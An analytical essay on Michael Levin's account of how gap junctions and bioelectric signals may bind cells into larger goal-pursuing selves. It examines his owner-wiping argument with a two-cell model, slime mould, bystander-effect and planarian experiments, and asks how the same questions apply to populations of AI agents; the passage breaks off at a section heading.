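# Binding Mechanisms That Merge Members into a Larger Self in Cells and AI Agent Populations

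## What it means for many members to become one self

An animal embryo soon consists of many thousands of cells, yet everyone counts it as one embryo. The material it is made of does not determine how many animals it will become. In many species, if an experimenter cuts an early embryo in half, each half grows into a whole, normal body. Identical twins come from a similar split that happens naturally. The cut changes which cells are in contact with each other but leaves their genes the same.

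A binding mechanism is whatever links members so that they sense, remember or act as one system. A larger self is a system of members that pursues and defends a goal that no member holds alone. "Self" is a functional term here and implies nothing about consciousness. In *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (2019), the biologist Michael Levin argued that cells merge into larger selves mainly by sharing electrical signals through channels between their interiors. He meant his definition of a self to cover systems made of any material, so researchers can also ask what might bind other populations into larger selves, including groups of AI agents that exchange messages, read from a shared memory or run as copies of one model.

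Cutting an embryo changes the number of bodies that form, while other experiments show cells making a choice together. The left and right sides of an embryo normally switch on different genes, which determines where the heart and other organs lie. Experimenters can disturb the physiology before this step so that the outcome becomes random: two left sides, two right sides, or the two swapped. If each cell chose at random on its own, the tissue would be speckled, but Levin reports that the whole region on one side takes on a single random identity shared by all its cells. This coordination is striking, but the atoms in a magnet also line up with their neighbours. It isn't enough to make a self in Levin's sense, which also requires a goal.

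### Cell voltage, gap junctions and setpoints

Every living cell keeps a voltage across its outer membrane. Protein pumps and channels move ions (charged atoms such as sodium and potassium) in and out, usually leaving the inside negative relative to the outside. Nerve cells change this voltage within milliseconds, while most other cells change it slowly and can hold a level for a long time. According to the Levin Lab's *Frequently Asked Questions*, biologists have known for more than a century that all cells maintain such a voltage, and shifts in it alter which genes a cell switches on and so what the tissue becomes. The lab also reports that the voltage matters more than the parts that produce it, since its experimenters got the same result with different channels and ions as long as the voltage was right.

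A gap junction is a protein channel that joins the interiors of two neighbouring cells and lets ions and small molecules pass between them. In the more familiar form of cell communication, one cell releases a molecule such as a hormone and another detects it with a receptor on its surface. Ions that pass through a gap junction instead enter the receiving cell and change its voltage directly. The channels also open and close, partly in response to voltage, which is why Levin compares them to transistors. A network of such parts can have more than one stable pattern of voltages. This gives it a very basic form of memory, because a brief signal can switch the network to a different pattern that persists after the signal ends, with no change to its DNA.

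The last piece of biology is the self-correcting loop. A thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with a setpoint, switches the heating on if the room is too cold, and measures again. The setpoint is the state the loop works to restore. Single cells use such loops to regulate their internal chemistry, and groups of cells appear to use them to regulate anatomy. An axolotl, a kind of salamander, regrows an amputated leg from wherever the cut was made, and growth stops when the leg is complete. Tadpoles whose eyes and jaws start in the wrong places still develop largely normal frog faces, because the organs move along abnormal paths and stop once the face is right.

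In cross-section, the wall of a newt's kidney tubule normally consists of about ten cells that signal to one another. When experimenters make the cells enormous, a single cell bends around itself to form a channel of the same diameter, using a different molecular mechanism. In *Mind Everywhere*, Levin and Resnik (2026) define intelligence as this capacity to reach one goal by different means, a definition they borrow from the psychologist William James.

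No single cell has a leg length or a facial layout. If the tissue corrects errors in these features, the setpoint must belong to the group. Where the group stores it is less clear. The Levin Lab argues that stable voltage patterns across the tissue hold the setpoint, much as electrical states hold information in a brain, but concedes that how tissues interpret those patterns is still poorly understood.

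### A self as whatever pursues a goal

Biologists have defined the individual by its genes, by natural selection acting on it as a unit, and by its immune system, among other things. Levin proposes to define it by its goals: a self is the set of parts that work together toward a specific state, and the kind and size of the goals it can pursue determine its boundary. Pursuing a goal requires a loop of something that measures, something that holds the setpoint and something that acts. In a body, different cells may supply different pieces of this loop, so a biologist who examines any one cell in detail may never see the loop. Finding the self therefore requires finding the whole loop and including every part that helps complete it. Levin compares the self's dependence on all these parts to a theorem that follows from a set of axioms but not from any one of them alone.

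The definition works for a worm, a termite nest or a robot, but applying it depends on identifying goals correctly. Levin admits that this is hard, especially in unfamiliar systems. A river always reaches the sea, but that doesn't make the sea its setpoint. Levin and Resnik hold that observation alone cannot establish that a system pursues goals, and that an experimenter has to disturb the system and see whether it returns to its setpoint.

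Levin introduced the cognitive light cone to compare selves. In physics, an event's light cone contains everything that could have influenced it or that it could influence, since nothing travels faster than light. A system's cognitive light cone is the range, in space and time, of the events it can measure and tries to affect. Levin's diagram of it puts the present moment at the centre. The vertical axis is time, with remembered events below and anticipated events above, and the horizontal axis shows all three dimensions of space as one.

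A tick has a tiny cone because it senses and acts on only what is immediately next to it, with little memory or anticipation. A dog remembers a good deal but looks ahead only a short way, and Levin thinks it impossible to get a dog to care about what will happen several miles away or in two weeks. Humans can remember up to about a century back, plan decades ahead, and sometimes try to change things on the scale of the planet. Some work for outcomes they will not live to see.

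These are illustrations, since Levin did not measure the cone of a tick or a dog. He calls the scheme semi-quantitative and says the diagrams still need to be filled in with behavioural data from real organisms and AI agents. A single outline also hides differences. In *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, Pezzulo and Levin (2026) now treat the cone as having many dimensions, including the complexity of the goals and the variety of means available, and warn that these need not grow together. A honey bee, for example, can navigate over a large area but has a short time horizon. They summarise the cone as showing the size of the largest goal a system can pursue. A bacterium tracks the sugar around it, while a human can store sugar for a cake and can also work to stabilise world food prices over the coming century.

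The same paper puts a single cell's goals at a scale of microns and minutes, and the goals of a tissue that rebuilds a limb at the scale of the limb. An account of binding has to explain this increase in scale.

### Equally selfish cells

Levin writes that cells in a body, free-living cells and even cancer cells are "equally selfish". All of them work only for themselves, but they differ in how large that self is. He therefore rejects the picture of a liver cell as a servant that has given up an independent life for the good of the body.

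In outline, Levin argues that a cell acts to reduce its stress, meaning the gap between its present conditions and the ones it works to maintain. It does this better if it can predict what is coming, and its neighbours are the easiest source of information about distant events. A cell deep inside a tissue, for example, can receive filtered information from the edge. Levin calls the drive to gather information infotaxis, by analogy with chemotaxis, the movement of bacteria along chemical gradients. Once many cells have connected, they all respond to events within the same boundary, and their corrections apply to the large structure they now sense together. An observer who looks at the whole sees cooperation, but no cell has sacrificed anything, because its "self" is now the organ. On this view, cancer is the reverse process, in which a cell loses contact with its neighbours and its self shrinks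 back to one cell.

Part of this is true by definition. If a cell's self is whatever the cell works to maintain, then a cell that maintains a liver is being selfish on the liver's behalf, and no observation could show otherwise. But Levin also makes a prediction that experiments could refute, which is that changing the communication between cells, without changing their genes, should change the size of the structure they maintain. His question also differs from the one evolutionary biologists usually ask. They explain the restraint of body cells largely by kinship, since the cells of a body descend from one egg and carry nearly the same genes. Kinship explains why selection favours this restraint, but not what keeps a particular cell working on a leg from hour to hour. Levin offers his account as a complement to the evolutionary ones.

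The weakest step in Levin's argument is the one from shared information to a shared goal, which he writes about as if it were inevitable. A heater set to 22 degrees and a cooler set to 18 can use the same thermometer and still work against each other. Members that pool their measurements also need something to make them correct toward the same state. Tissue may well have this, if the voltage pattern that the cells share also encodes the setpoint. Even then, the same may not hold for other systems that share information.

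Smaller selves also persist within a larger one. A liver cell still regulates its own chemistry, while the liver and the animal each have their own targets. Levin describes most living systems as several nested, overlapping selves that sometimes work at cross-purposes. Wilhelm Roux, one of the founders of embryology, had already written of a struggle of the parts within an embryo. On Levin's account, an inner self persists only as far as it restricts the flow of information from its neighbours and so keeps some states of its own. Cells that share too little stay separate, while those that share too much become what Levin calls a "homogenous soup", too alike to do different jobs. Binding therefore needs channels that can open and close.

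Selves also come in degrees. A teratoma is a tumour that can contain teeth, hair, skin and muscle. Its cells can organise themselves into structures as large and specific as a tooth, but the tumour has no body plan. Levin places it between a single cell and a whole body, and on his view it has no exact number of selves.

### Whether tissue deserves cognitive words

Levin's vocabulary meets more resistance than his experiments, and he limits what he means by it. He uses "goal" as a control engineer would, for a state that a feedback system works to maintain, whether or not the system knows it has a goal. He judges metaphors, such as saying that a tissue "remembers", by whether they lead to better prediction and control in the laboratory. He makes no claims about consciousness in the main argument of the 2019 paper.

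Levin does not keep strictly to that last limit. In his closing remarks he speculates that there may be something it is like to be a tissue or an organ, and he allows that his model could count as a form of panpsychism, the view that mind is present throughout nature. Levin and Resnik take a narrower position, saying that they are not defending panpsychism and that they leave the problem of subjective experience alone. Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, says that others can explore his hypotheses about how electrical networks scale up the goals of cells without accepting his wider commitment to finding minds everywhere.

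The main objection to calling tissue cognitive is that it makes the word meaningless. Critics say that cells follow chemistry and that talk of goals and memory adds nothing to the explanation. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims, who are broadly sympathetic to the study of cognition in simple organisms, sort the critics' case into several arguments in *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary* (2025). Loy and colleagues hold that there is no irrefutable evidence that "learning" in organisms without neurons resembles what cognitive scientists study under that name. Fred Adams argues that cognition, by the meaning of the word, requires mental states that represent things under one description and not another, as when someone believes that the morning star is bright but doubts that the evening star is, although both are Venus. He thinks bacteria have no such states. Carrie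 Figdor argues that describing a bacterium and an animal with the same equations for feedback control cannot show that both kinds of behaviour are cognition, because the equations leave out how the two are related, by descent or in concept.

Levin answers the "just chemistry" objection by pointing out that human brains are also entirely chemistry, yet nobody concludes that people have no memories. Levin and Resnik compare the critic to someone who says that algorithms do not exist because the equations of electromagnetism already describe every electron in the computer. A lower-level description is always available, but the better description is the one that lets an experimenter do the most with the least effort. They cite a frog leg that regrew over a year and a half after treatment during only the first 24 hours, without anyone having to direct the cells after that.

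The reply answers the chemistry objection well but is weaker against Figdor. A row of dominoes also turns a small push into a large, orderly result, and a model can be useful for controlling a thing without showing what kind of thing it is. The Levin Lab draws a better distinction, between processes that simply run forward from a starting state and processes that take new actions to reach the same end after a disturbance. Talk of goals helps explain only the second kind, which includes the development of the tadpole's face but not the fall of the dominoes.

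Approaches of this kind may be too permissive, a worry that Sims addresses in *A Continuum of Intentionality* when answering Adams. Levin's own statements do not settle how simple a system can be and still have goals. Levin and Resnik attribute minimal intelligence to a thermostat but not to a lump of granite, because the granite shows neither persistence nor flexibility. The Levin Lab says that even a bowling ball rolling downhill has a tiny goal. These statements are compatible if a system can have a goal without intelligence, but if a bowling ball has a goal, then having one is not enough to make something a self. In *Cognition all the way down 2.0*, Chis Ciure and Levin (2025) try to base the argument on a quantity, the efficiency with which a living system searches through the possible solutions to a problem. If that can be measured reliably across very different systems, the argument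 would depend much less on how terms such as "goal" are defined.

Whether we call these processes "cognitive" matters little to the question of binding, because the left and right sides of an embryo coordinate and a regrowing leg corrects its own length either way. Figdor's point matters when the comparison moves from tissue to software, where it is most tempting to infer that two systems are alike because the same diagram describes both.

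### AI agents and the things they can share

An AI agent is a running language model, or another trained program, that takes actions toward a task. A language model by itself only produces text, one small piece at a time. Developers turn it into an agent by running it in a loop. The model writes text, a surrounding program carries out any commands in it, such as searching the web or running code, and the results come back as new input. The model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that are set during training and determine how it responds. They normally stay constant while the model runs. A company can start a thousand copies from one set of weights, and the copies will behave differently only because they pick words partly by chance and because each has a different context. The context is the instructions, messages, documents and earlier output that a running model can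 consult at a given moment. It has a maximum length, and the copy cannot then consult anything outside it.

The KV cache stores the context in the model's internal format rather than as words. As a language model processes each piece of text, it computes lists of numbers called keys and values. Later steps of the computation use the keys to find relevant earlier pieces, and take the values from them. Storing these lists means the model does not have to reprocess all the text each time it adds a word. Reward is a number that scores behaviour during training, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Once training ends, the reward usually plays no further part. Training on a reward does not guarantee that the resulting agent pursues the reward, or what its designers hoped the reward would measure.

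If Levin is right, the voltage pattern in tissue carries signals between cells, stores the memory and holds the setpoint, so cells that share the pattern share all three. In AI agents, different parts serve these functions. Messages enter the context, long-standing dispositions are stored in the weights, and the goal may come from instructions, training, or some mixture that nobody has fully traced. Developers can join agents through one of these and leave the others separate, so a population of agents may be closely bound in one respect and not at all in another.

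### Three questions for any binding mechanism

That makes it unwise to ask only whether a population "is one self". The same three questions apply to gap junctions, messages, and shared context, weights or rewards.

1. Does the mechanism hide where a signal came from? A convenient name for this is owner-wiping: a signal that arrives through a gap junction, Levin claims, carries no mark of the cell it came from, so the receiving cell cannot treat it as someone else's. A text message with a sender's name on it is plainly different. Other cases are less obvious, and the answer has to come from what the receiver can in fact tell apart.

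2. Does it widen what the members sense and affect? A cell in the middle of a tissue that responds to damage at the edge has a larger reach than it had alone, in space and perhaps also in time. This is the easiest of the three to satisfy. A telephone does it for two people without making them one person.

3. Does the whole then hold and defend a goal that no member holds? Good results from a group are not enough, nor is agreement among its members. If every agent has the complete task written in its instructions, each one already holds the goal. If one agent keeps the plan and gives orders, the goal is that agent's. Researchers have proposed other criteria of individuality, but for this one the experiment is fairly direct. Push the whole away from its target, by a means for which nobody prepared it, and see whether it returns. Then take the members out one at a time and check whether any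 of them, alone, still works toward the same state.

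## Shared memory through gap junctions: the argument that signals lose their owner

Insulin released by the pancreas binds to receptors on the surface of muscle and fat cells. Each cell can weaken this signal by pulling some of its receptors inside, so the same amount of insulin has less effect.

A calcium ion that crosses a gap junction bypasses the receptors and enters a cell that already uses calcium as an internal signal. Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)*, bases his account of merging on this direct entry. In his hypothetical example, a damaged cell responds with a spike of calcium, some of which spreads to its neighbour and causes a spike there too. The ions carry no mark of where the damage happened. Levin calls this a kind of false memory for the neighbour but a true memory for the pair, since one of the two cells was damaged.

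### The argument in six premises

Spelled out, the route from a stray ion to a larger self has six steps.

1. A molecule or ion that crosses a gap junction arrives inside the receiving cell.
2. It carries no mark of where it came from.
3. The receiving cell therefore responds as if the original event had happened to it.
4. As such signals spread and mix, the joined cells come to share one memory of what has happened to any of them.
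5. No cell can then hide information from a neighbour, or profit by harming it, because the effects come back.
6. The unit that pursues goals is now the group.

*Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022), which Levin wrote with a scholar of Buddhism and three others, contains all six steps in a single paragraph. They call the result a "mind meld". They argue that once a signal has spread across a few cells, it becomes very hard to track which cell has which information, and so hard to maintain any distinction between "I" and "you". They put premise 5 in the strongest terms, claiming that properly coupled cells cannot hide information from each other at all, and that any injury one cell does to its neighbour will affect the first cell too within seconds.

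Levin is more careful in TAME, which he wrote alone. He says there that gap junctions only partly erase the ownership of signals, which makes the argument much easier to defend.

Premise 2 also needs to be more exact, because ordinary chemical signals rarely identify their sender either. A muscle cell, for example, cannot tell one pancreatic cell's insulin from another's. Its receptors do separate outside signals from those that start inside the cell, and a gap junction bypasses that separation. Owner-wiping is therefore best understood as the loss of the line between "mine" and "not mine".

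Voltage reveals even less about its origin than a calcium ion does. Many mixtures of ions produce the same voltage, so the voltage a cell responds to does not identify the ion or channel responsible, let alone the cell where the change began.

### Two cells sharing one signal

A small calculation shows how fast ownership can disappear. It is only an illustration, with round numbers that nobody measured in a tissue. Let x1 and x2 be the amounts of a signalling molecule in two joined cells. Each cell breaks the molecule down at rate k, and the molecule flows from the fuller cell to the emptier one at a rate g times the difference between them:

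dx1/dt = −k·x1 + g·(x2 − x1)

dx2/dt = −k·x2 + g·(x1 − x2)

Adding the equations cancels the flow between the cells, so the total shrinks at rate k alone. Subtracting them gives a difference that shrinks at rate k + 2g, because every unit that crosses lowers one side and raises the other. If the first cell starts with 10 units and the second with none, the solution is:

x1 = 5·(e^(−kt) + e^(−(k+2g)t))

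x2 = 5·(e^(−kt) − e^(−(k+2g)t))

With k = 0.1 and g = 1 per minute, the amounts change as follows.

| Minutes | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 1 | 5.14 | 3.91 | 9.05 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 4.17 | 4.02 | 8.19 | 0.15 |

After two minutes, more than 80 percent of the molecule remains, but someone measuring both cells would struggle to tell which one it came from.

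That result depends heavily on g. The difference between the cells divided by their total equals e^(−2gt), which doesn't involve k. With g = 1, this ratio halves about every 21 seconds. With g = 0.01, it takes about 35 minutes to halve, while the molecule itself halves in about 7, so most of the signal decays before it mixes. After two minutes, the weakly joined cells hold 8.03 and 0.16, so it is still obvious which one the signal came from. Mixing obscures the signal's origin to a degree that depends on how fast the signal mixes relative to its decay.

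The calculation also shows that the pair keeps a good record of how much signal there was but loses almost all information about where it started. If the pair starts at (0, 10) instead of (10, 0), the cells hold 4.02 and 4.17 after two minutes. If it starts at (5, 5), both hold 4.09. Tissue repair depends on information about where the wound is, and an embryo's head end has to remain different from its tail end. Levin warns about this "homogenous soup", which is why his account needs channels that can close. But closing a channel also restores some of the cells' individual ownership of their signals. Levin needs the channels open enough to merge the cells and closed enough to leave them with different jobs, and the premises alone don't determine the right balance.

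### What crosses the channel and what it gives away

Premise 1 is true only of ions and small molecules, because a gap junction blocks anything with a mass above very roughly a thousand hydrogen atoms. Sugars and small messenger molecules fit through, but nearly all proteins are too large, and genes stay in their own cell. Vertebrates also have about twenty versions of the channel protein, and the version affects which sizes and charges of molecule the channel lets through most easily. Much of a cell's lasting state consists of which genes are active and which proteins it has made, and none of this crosses directly. Any memory the cells share must therefore take the form of voltages and small molecules, or of changes that these set off.

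Gap junctions can also close, and a very high level of calcium can close them, which complicates Levin's example. When a heart muscle cell is severely damaged, calcium floods in, its gap junctions shut, and the surrounding cells go on beating. Physiologists have known since the nineteenth century that heart muscle seals itself off from an injury in this way. A modest rise in calcium may well spread as Levin describes, but a very large one tends to restore the boundary between the cell and its neighbours.

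Calcium doesn't travel far inside a cell, because proteins bind it quickly. In many tissues, the calcium wave after an injury depends on a small messenger called IP3, which crosses the gap junction and makes the next cell release calcium from its own internal stores. This fits Levin's argument, since the calcium in the neighbour's spike is its own. But damaged cells also spill ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy, into the surrounding fluid, where nearby cells detect it with surface receptors. If an injury wave travels by both routes, the neighbour also receives a signal from outside, which may be a clue that the injury happened elsewhere. The wave may therefore be a a weaker example of a signal with no owner.

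There are other possible clues to a signal's origin. In the two-cell calculation, the level in the first cell falls from the start, while the level in the second rises for about a minute and a half, peaks near 4.09 and then falls. A cell whose chemistry is sensitive to the rate of change could tell these histories apart. A signal that has crossed many cells arrives weaker and more spread out in time, which gives some hint of distance. It also enters on one side of the cell, so it is briefly more concentrated there. Some gap junctions also pass current more easily in one direction than the other. Single cells can use such information. Bacteria compare concentrations from one moment to the next as they swim, and crawling cells compare concentrations at their front and back.

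Experiments are needed to determine whether cells in a tissue use such clues to tell imported signals from their own. Levin allows for such clues when he uses the word "partial", but not in his calcium example, where the receiving cell cannot tell the difference at all.

### Learned behaviour in fused slime moulds

A calcium spike fades within seconds or minutes. To count as a memory, as it does in premises 3 and 4, it should leave a lasting change that alters what the receiver does later. The best evidence of such a change comes from *Physarum polycephalum*, a yellow slime mould that merges without needing gap junctions. It is a single cell with thousands of nuclei and can spread over about a square metre. It can break apart when it meets an obstacle and fuse with other slime moulds, according to *blob can learn and teach* from the French research agency CNRS.

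Slime moulds can also get used to things, a simple form of learning that biologists call habituation. *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of slime mould cognition, describes an experiment in which a bridge containing quinine, a bitter repellent, separated each mould from its food. At first the moulds held back, but over five days of repeated trials they held back less and less. Moulds that had got used to quinine still avoided caffeine, and those used to caffeine still avoided quinine, which rules out simple fatigue. The aversion came back after two days without either substance, according to Quanta Magazine's *Slime Molds Remember — but Do They Learn?*

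Vogel and Dussutour (2016), in *Direct transfer of learned behaviour via cell fusion in non-neural organisms*, asked whether one slime mould could pass this habituation to another. They used salt as the repellent, let habituated moulds fuse with naive ones that had never encountered it, and later separated them. According to the press release reprinted in Space Daily's *The blob can learn and teach*, the naive moulds that had spent three hours joined to a habituated partner ignored the salt, while all the other naive ones avoided it. Under the microscope, the researchers saw that a vein had formed between the two moulds after three hours, and they concluded that the information travelled through it.

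So a learned response can move from one body to another through a shared interior, and the receiver still acts on it after they separate. This supports premises 3 and 4, but it is weaker evidence about gap junctions because fusion opens a far wider passage. Vogel and Dussutour note that fusing cells can exchange whole organelles, the specialised structures inside a cell.

It is also unclear what passed between the moulds. Yoneoka and Takamatsu (2023), in *Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network*, say that habituation involves chemicals stored inside the mould, but that how these change its behaviour is unclear. Sodium is the obvious candidate in the salt experiments, and Levin himself describes the stored salt as the memory trace. Aurélie Boussard, Dussutour and colleagues later found that absorbing sodium for two hours was enough to habituate naive moulds.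 The habituated mould may therefore simply pass some of its salt to the other.

A memory trace has to be some physical thing, so salt can serve as one if it changes later behaviour in the right way, although a sceptic could object that two people who share a bottle of wine have not shared a memory. The sodium explanation even makes the experiment a very pure case of premise 2, since all sodium ions are identical. But it weakens the step from there to anything as rich as a shared history, because a store of salt records very little beyond the fact that salt was present.

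Dussutour told CNRS News that she wanted to fuse a mould habituated to quinine with one habituated to salt, to see whether they would exchange what they had learned and retain both. That would test for a common memory much better than a transfer in one direction. In a commentary on the experiment, the biologist Daniel Rozen asked whether some individuals cheat by acquiring information while withholding their own. If moulds that mix their contents might cheat, cells connected only by narrow, gated channels might too.

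### The bystander effect

Gap junctions can also spread harm between cells, as cancer researchers found with an experimental gene therapy. They insert a herpes virus gene into tumour cells and then give the drug ganciclovir. The viral enzyme attaches a phosphate group to the drug, and the cell's own enzymes finish converting it into a poison that blocks DNA copying. The treatment also killed many neighbouring cells that lacked the viral gene and should have survived, which researchers named the bystander effect. The phosphate gives the drug an electric charge that makes crossing a membrane difficult, which suggested that it travelled through gap junctions.

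In the mid-1990s Marc Mesnil, Hiroshi Yamasaki and colleagues tested this with HeLa cells, a line of human cancer cells that has almost no working gap junctions. When they mixed HeLa cells that had the viral gene with others that lacked it, the drug killed only the cells with the gene. When they repeated the experiment with HeLa cells given the gene for a gap junction protein, the cells without the viral gene died too. These cells survived when the two kinds of cell grew without touching.

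This experiment isolates the gap junction far better than slime mould fusion does, because adding a single channel protein changed the outcome. It strongly supports premise 1, since the untreated cell has no viral enzyme, yet the enzyme's product acts inside it just as it does in the neighbouring cell. But the poison could kill the cell even if the cell could detect where it came from. The bystander effect is therefore compatible with premises 2 and 3 but does not test them, and it has no bearing on memory.

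Researchers have also found the opposite result, the Good Samaritan effect, in which untreated neighbours can draw off enough of the toxic product to save the cell that makes it. The two-cell calculation predicts both outcomes, because spreading a dose over two cells may kill both or neither, depending on how much it takes to kill one. Levin makes a similar point about voltage. A gap junction dilutes a disturbance in one cell but also lets that cell's neighbours change its state.

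### Whether a coupled cell can still cheat

Levin puts premise 5 in terms of the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, both get 3 if they cooperate and both get 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, so two rational players end up with 1 each. Levin adds two moves, merging and splitting, and argues that players who have merged can no longer defect.

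A partial merger can also change the outcome. Suppose that winnings leak, so that each player keeps a share 1 − m of their own and receives a share m of the other's. Defecting against a cooperator now brings 5(1 − m), which is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation once m is above 0.4. Cooperating with a defector brings 5m, which is more than the 1 from mutual defection once m is above 0.2. Players can still defect, but when more than 40 percent of the winnings leak across, each does best to cooperate whatever the other does.

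This helps Levin's case, but only for gains and losses that leak through gap junctions. A cell can also harm its neighbours by using up their oxygen, crowding them, or releasing proteins too large to come back through a gap junction. That alone makes it too strong to claim, as Doctor and colleagues do, that a coupled cell cannot do anything injurious to its neighbour.

Cells can also close their channels. According to Levin, this is how a cell turns cancerous, and in his version of the game it counts as splitting. Premise 5 therefore rules out successful cheating only while a cell stays connected. It doesn't explain why a cell that stood to gain from leaving would stay. Levin's answer, infotaxis, is that a connected cell can predict more of what will happen to it. That is a reason to stay only while the information is worth more than what the cell could gain alone, and nobody has measured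 either value. Levin accepts that cells in a healthy body still compete with one another.

### From a shared memory to a shared goal

Even if the first five premises held perfectly, the sixth would not follow. In the two-cell example, each cell works to bring its own level down to zero, and the pair does the same, so joining the cells gave them a common history but no new goal.

The problem is clearer when the cells have different setpoints. Suppose the first cell works toward a level of 10 and the second toward 0, with k and g as before. The levels settle at 5.24 and 4.76, where the first cell adds the molecule exactly as fast as the second removes it. The pair returns to these levels after a disturbance, although neither cell has them as its setpoint. This return is not enough to credit the pair with a goal of its own, because the cells are in a stalemate. Both remain far from their setpoints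 and keep spending energy to reach them. By contrast, the cells growing a salamander's leg stop when it is complete.

Levin's reply depends on how the tissue stores its setpoint. In TAME he argues that coupling enlarges every part of the self-correcting loop, so the group measures a larger region, holds a more complex setpoint and acts on a larger scale. The group can hold a setpoint because feedback between voltage and channels gives the network several stable voltage patterns, one of which it returns to after a disturbance. He compares such a tissue to a Hopfield network, a simple artificial neural network that stores patterns as stable states and can restore a whole pattern from a fragment. The two-cell equations can't do this because they have only one resting state.

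This answer has merit, but it attributes the shared goal to the feedback between voltage and channels rather than to the loss of origin. Two cells could lose all trace of which signals came from which cell and still have no stored pattern to work toward. The evidence for premise 6 therefore has to come from experiments in which researchers alter the voltage pattern or the connections and observe what the tissue then builds.

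Heart muscle suggests that strong coupling isn't enough to give cells larger goals. Its cells are among the most strongly coupled in the body, and their gap junctions pass current so quickly that each chamber contracts almost as one. But a small patch of pacemaker cells starts the beat, and nerves and hormones adjust its rate, so much of the control belongs to particular cells or lies outside the heart. If stronger coupling were enough for larger goals, heart muscle should be excellent at restoring its own shape, but after a heart attack, an adult human heart replaces very little of the lost muscle and fills the gap with scar.

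Levin could say that heart cells share too much to do anything more complicated than beat together, or that the heart pursues goals other than its shape. He mentions clinical data that suggest the heart can learn. Either reply may be right, but in making either one he would concede that the amount of coupling isn't decisive and that the coupled cells have to form the right kind of circuit.

The brain raises the opposite doubt, that binding may not require signals to lose their owner at all. Nerve cells communicate mostly by releasing chemicals that other nerve cells detect with surface receptors, which on Levin's account is the sort of signaling that keeps self and other apart. Yet an animal with a brain is the clearest case of many cells acting as one self. *Bioelectric networks* (Levin 2023) gives the example of a rat that learns to press a lever for food. The skin cells of its paw touch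 the lever and the cells of its gut receive the food, but no single cell has both experiences, so the memory that connects them belongs to the whole rat. This illustrates premise 4, but the rat's nervous system makes that connection largely through chemical signals and receptors.

Levin notes that most general anaesthetics block gap junctions, and he takes the loss of the self under anaesthesia as support for his view. This evidence is weak because the same drugs also act on receptors for chemical signals between nerve cells, which most pharmacologists consider their main targets. Levin gives a better reply in the conclusion of TAME, where he calls gap junctions a "hydrogen atom" for studying how cells merge, meaning the simplest case, and says that many other materials can no doubt do the same job. On that reading, wiping a signal's owner is one possible aid to binding. It does not seem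 to be needed in large amounts, since the brain forms a larger self without much of it. Strong coupling also seems insufficient, since heart cells are strongly coupled but do not appear to form a larger self.

### How to test owner-wiping itself

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of owner-wiping. The slime mould and bystander experiments show that things cross from one interior to another and take effect there. Levin claims that the receiving cell also cannot distinguish such an import from a signal of its own. One test would be to give a cell the same rise in calcium twice, once through a gap junction from its neighbour and once by releasing calcium inside the cell with a flash of light, matching the size and timing as closely as possible. If the cell switched on different genes in the two cases, it could tell them apart.

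A further experiment would have to show that the loss of ownership matters. The experimenter would leave the cells coupled, add some clue to the origin of each signal, and see whether the tissue became worse at a collective task such as restoring its shape. Levin has proposed giving single-celled species the genes for gap junction proteins and ion channels to see whether they begin to form a larger body. Even if they did, that would not show that the loss of ownership was the cause, because the new channels would spread current and messenger molecules among the cells as well as hiding their origin.

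## What happens when living cells are joined or cut off

Levin predicts that the connections between cells set the size of their goals. Cells that merge should be able to store larger setpoints, such as the pattern of a whole organ (Pezzulo and Levin's example), while cells cut off from the network should go back to looking after only themselves. Flatworms give good evidence that tissue stores large setpoints. The evidence for the claim about isolated cells comes mostly from cancer and is much more mixed.

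### Flatworms that grow a second head

Planarians are small flatworms that can rebuild a whole body from a fragment. If someone cuts one in half, the front half grows a new tail and the back half grows a new head. The cells on the two sides of the cut were neighbours a moment earlier, so their position alone can hardly explain why one group makes a tail and the other a head. Nogi and Levin (2005) reasoned in *Characterization of innexin gene expression and functional roles of gap-junctional communication* that each wound needs information from the rest of the fragment. For example, a wound that receives signals from a tail at the far end can make a head. They suspected that these signals travel through gap junctions.

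They found 13 genes for gap junction proteins in their species, *Dugesia japonica*, so silencing one might do nothing because the others could cover for it. Instead they used heptanol, an alcohol that closes gap junctions of every type. They cut worms into pieces, kept the pieces in dilute heptanol for two days and then moved them to clean water. Of 423 treated trunk fragments, 43 percent became more head-like at the rear. The mildest cases lacked a tail or had an extra pharynx, the tube a planarian feeds through. In the most extreme cases, 16 percent of the total, the worm had a complete head at each end, with a brain in both. All 107 fragments in plain spring water regrew normally. (The paper's discussion puts the effect at about 57 percent, but that seems to be the share that came out normal.)

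Hexanol, a similar alcohol that blocks gap junctions only weakly, never produced a second head, although some of the worms failed to grow a proper tail. The lab had also treated several thousand worms with drugs against various ion channels and pumps, and none grew a second head. A simple poison would be more likely to stop growth than to produce a well-formed head with two eyes.

Two-headed planarians occasionally appear without treatment. *Bipolarity in planarians is not induced by space travel*, part of a dispute over worms that had been in orbit, mentions four from a single culture of a species other than *D. japonica*. Levin's group replied in *Space travel has effects on planarian regeneration* that two-headed worms are very rare among the many thousands of *D. japonica* it has recorded over 17 years. Chance does not plausibly explain a rate of about one in six.

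In *Long-range Neural and Gap Junction Protein-mediated Cues Control Polarity During Planarian Regeneration*, Oviedo, Morokuma and colleagues (2009) linked the second head to three specific gap junction proteins and to signals from the nervous system, which makes it harder to attribute the second head to a side effect of the alcohol. They also found that the change lasts. According to the review *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration*, two-headed worms cut again in plain water regrow as two-headed worms, long after the alcohol has left their tissues.

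A later experiment used octanol, another alcohol that blocks gap junctions. Mika reports in *Flatworms’ Synapses Steer Body Shape* that 72 percent of the worms regenerated normally, 25 percent grew two heads and 3 percent did not regenerate. The drug had also affected the worms that looked normal. When Fallon Durant, Levin and colleagues cut them again in plain water, they got roughly the same mix of one-headed and two-headed animals. Before this second cut, these normal-looking worms had normal tissues, stem cell distribution and activity in the main head and tail genes, but their voltage pattern was different. The team could restore normal regeneration by changing the voltage.

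### Whether the worms have a new goal

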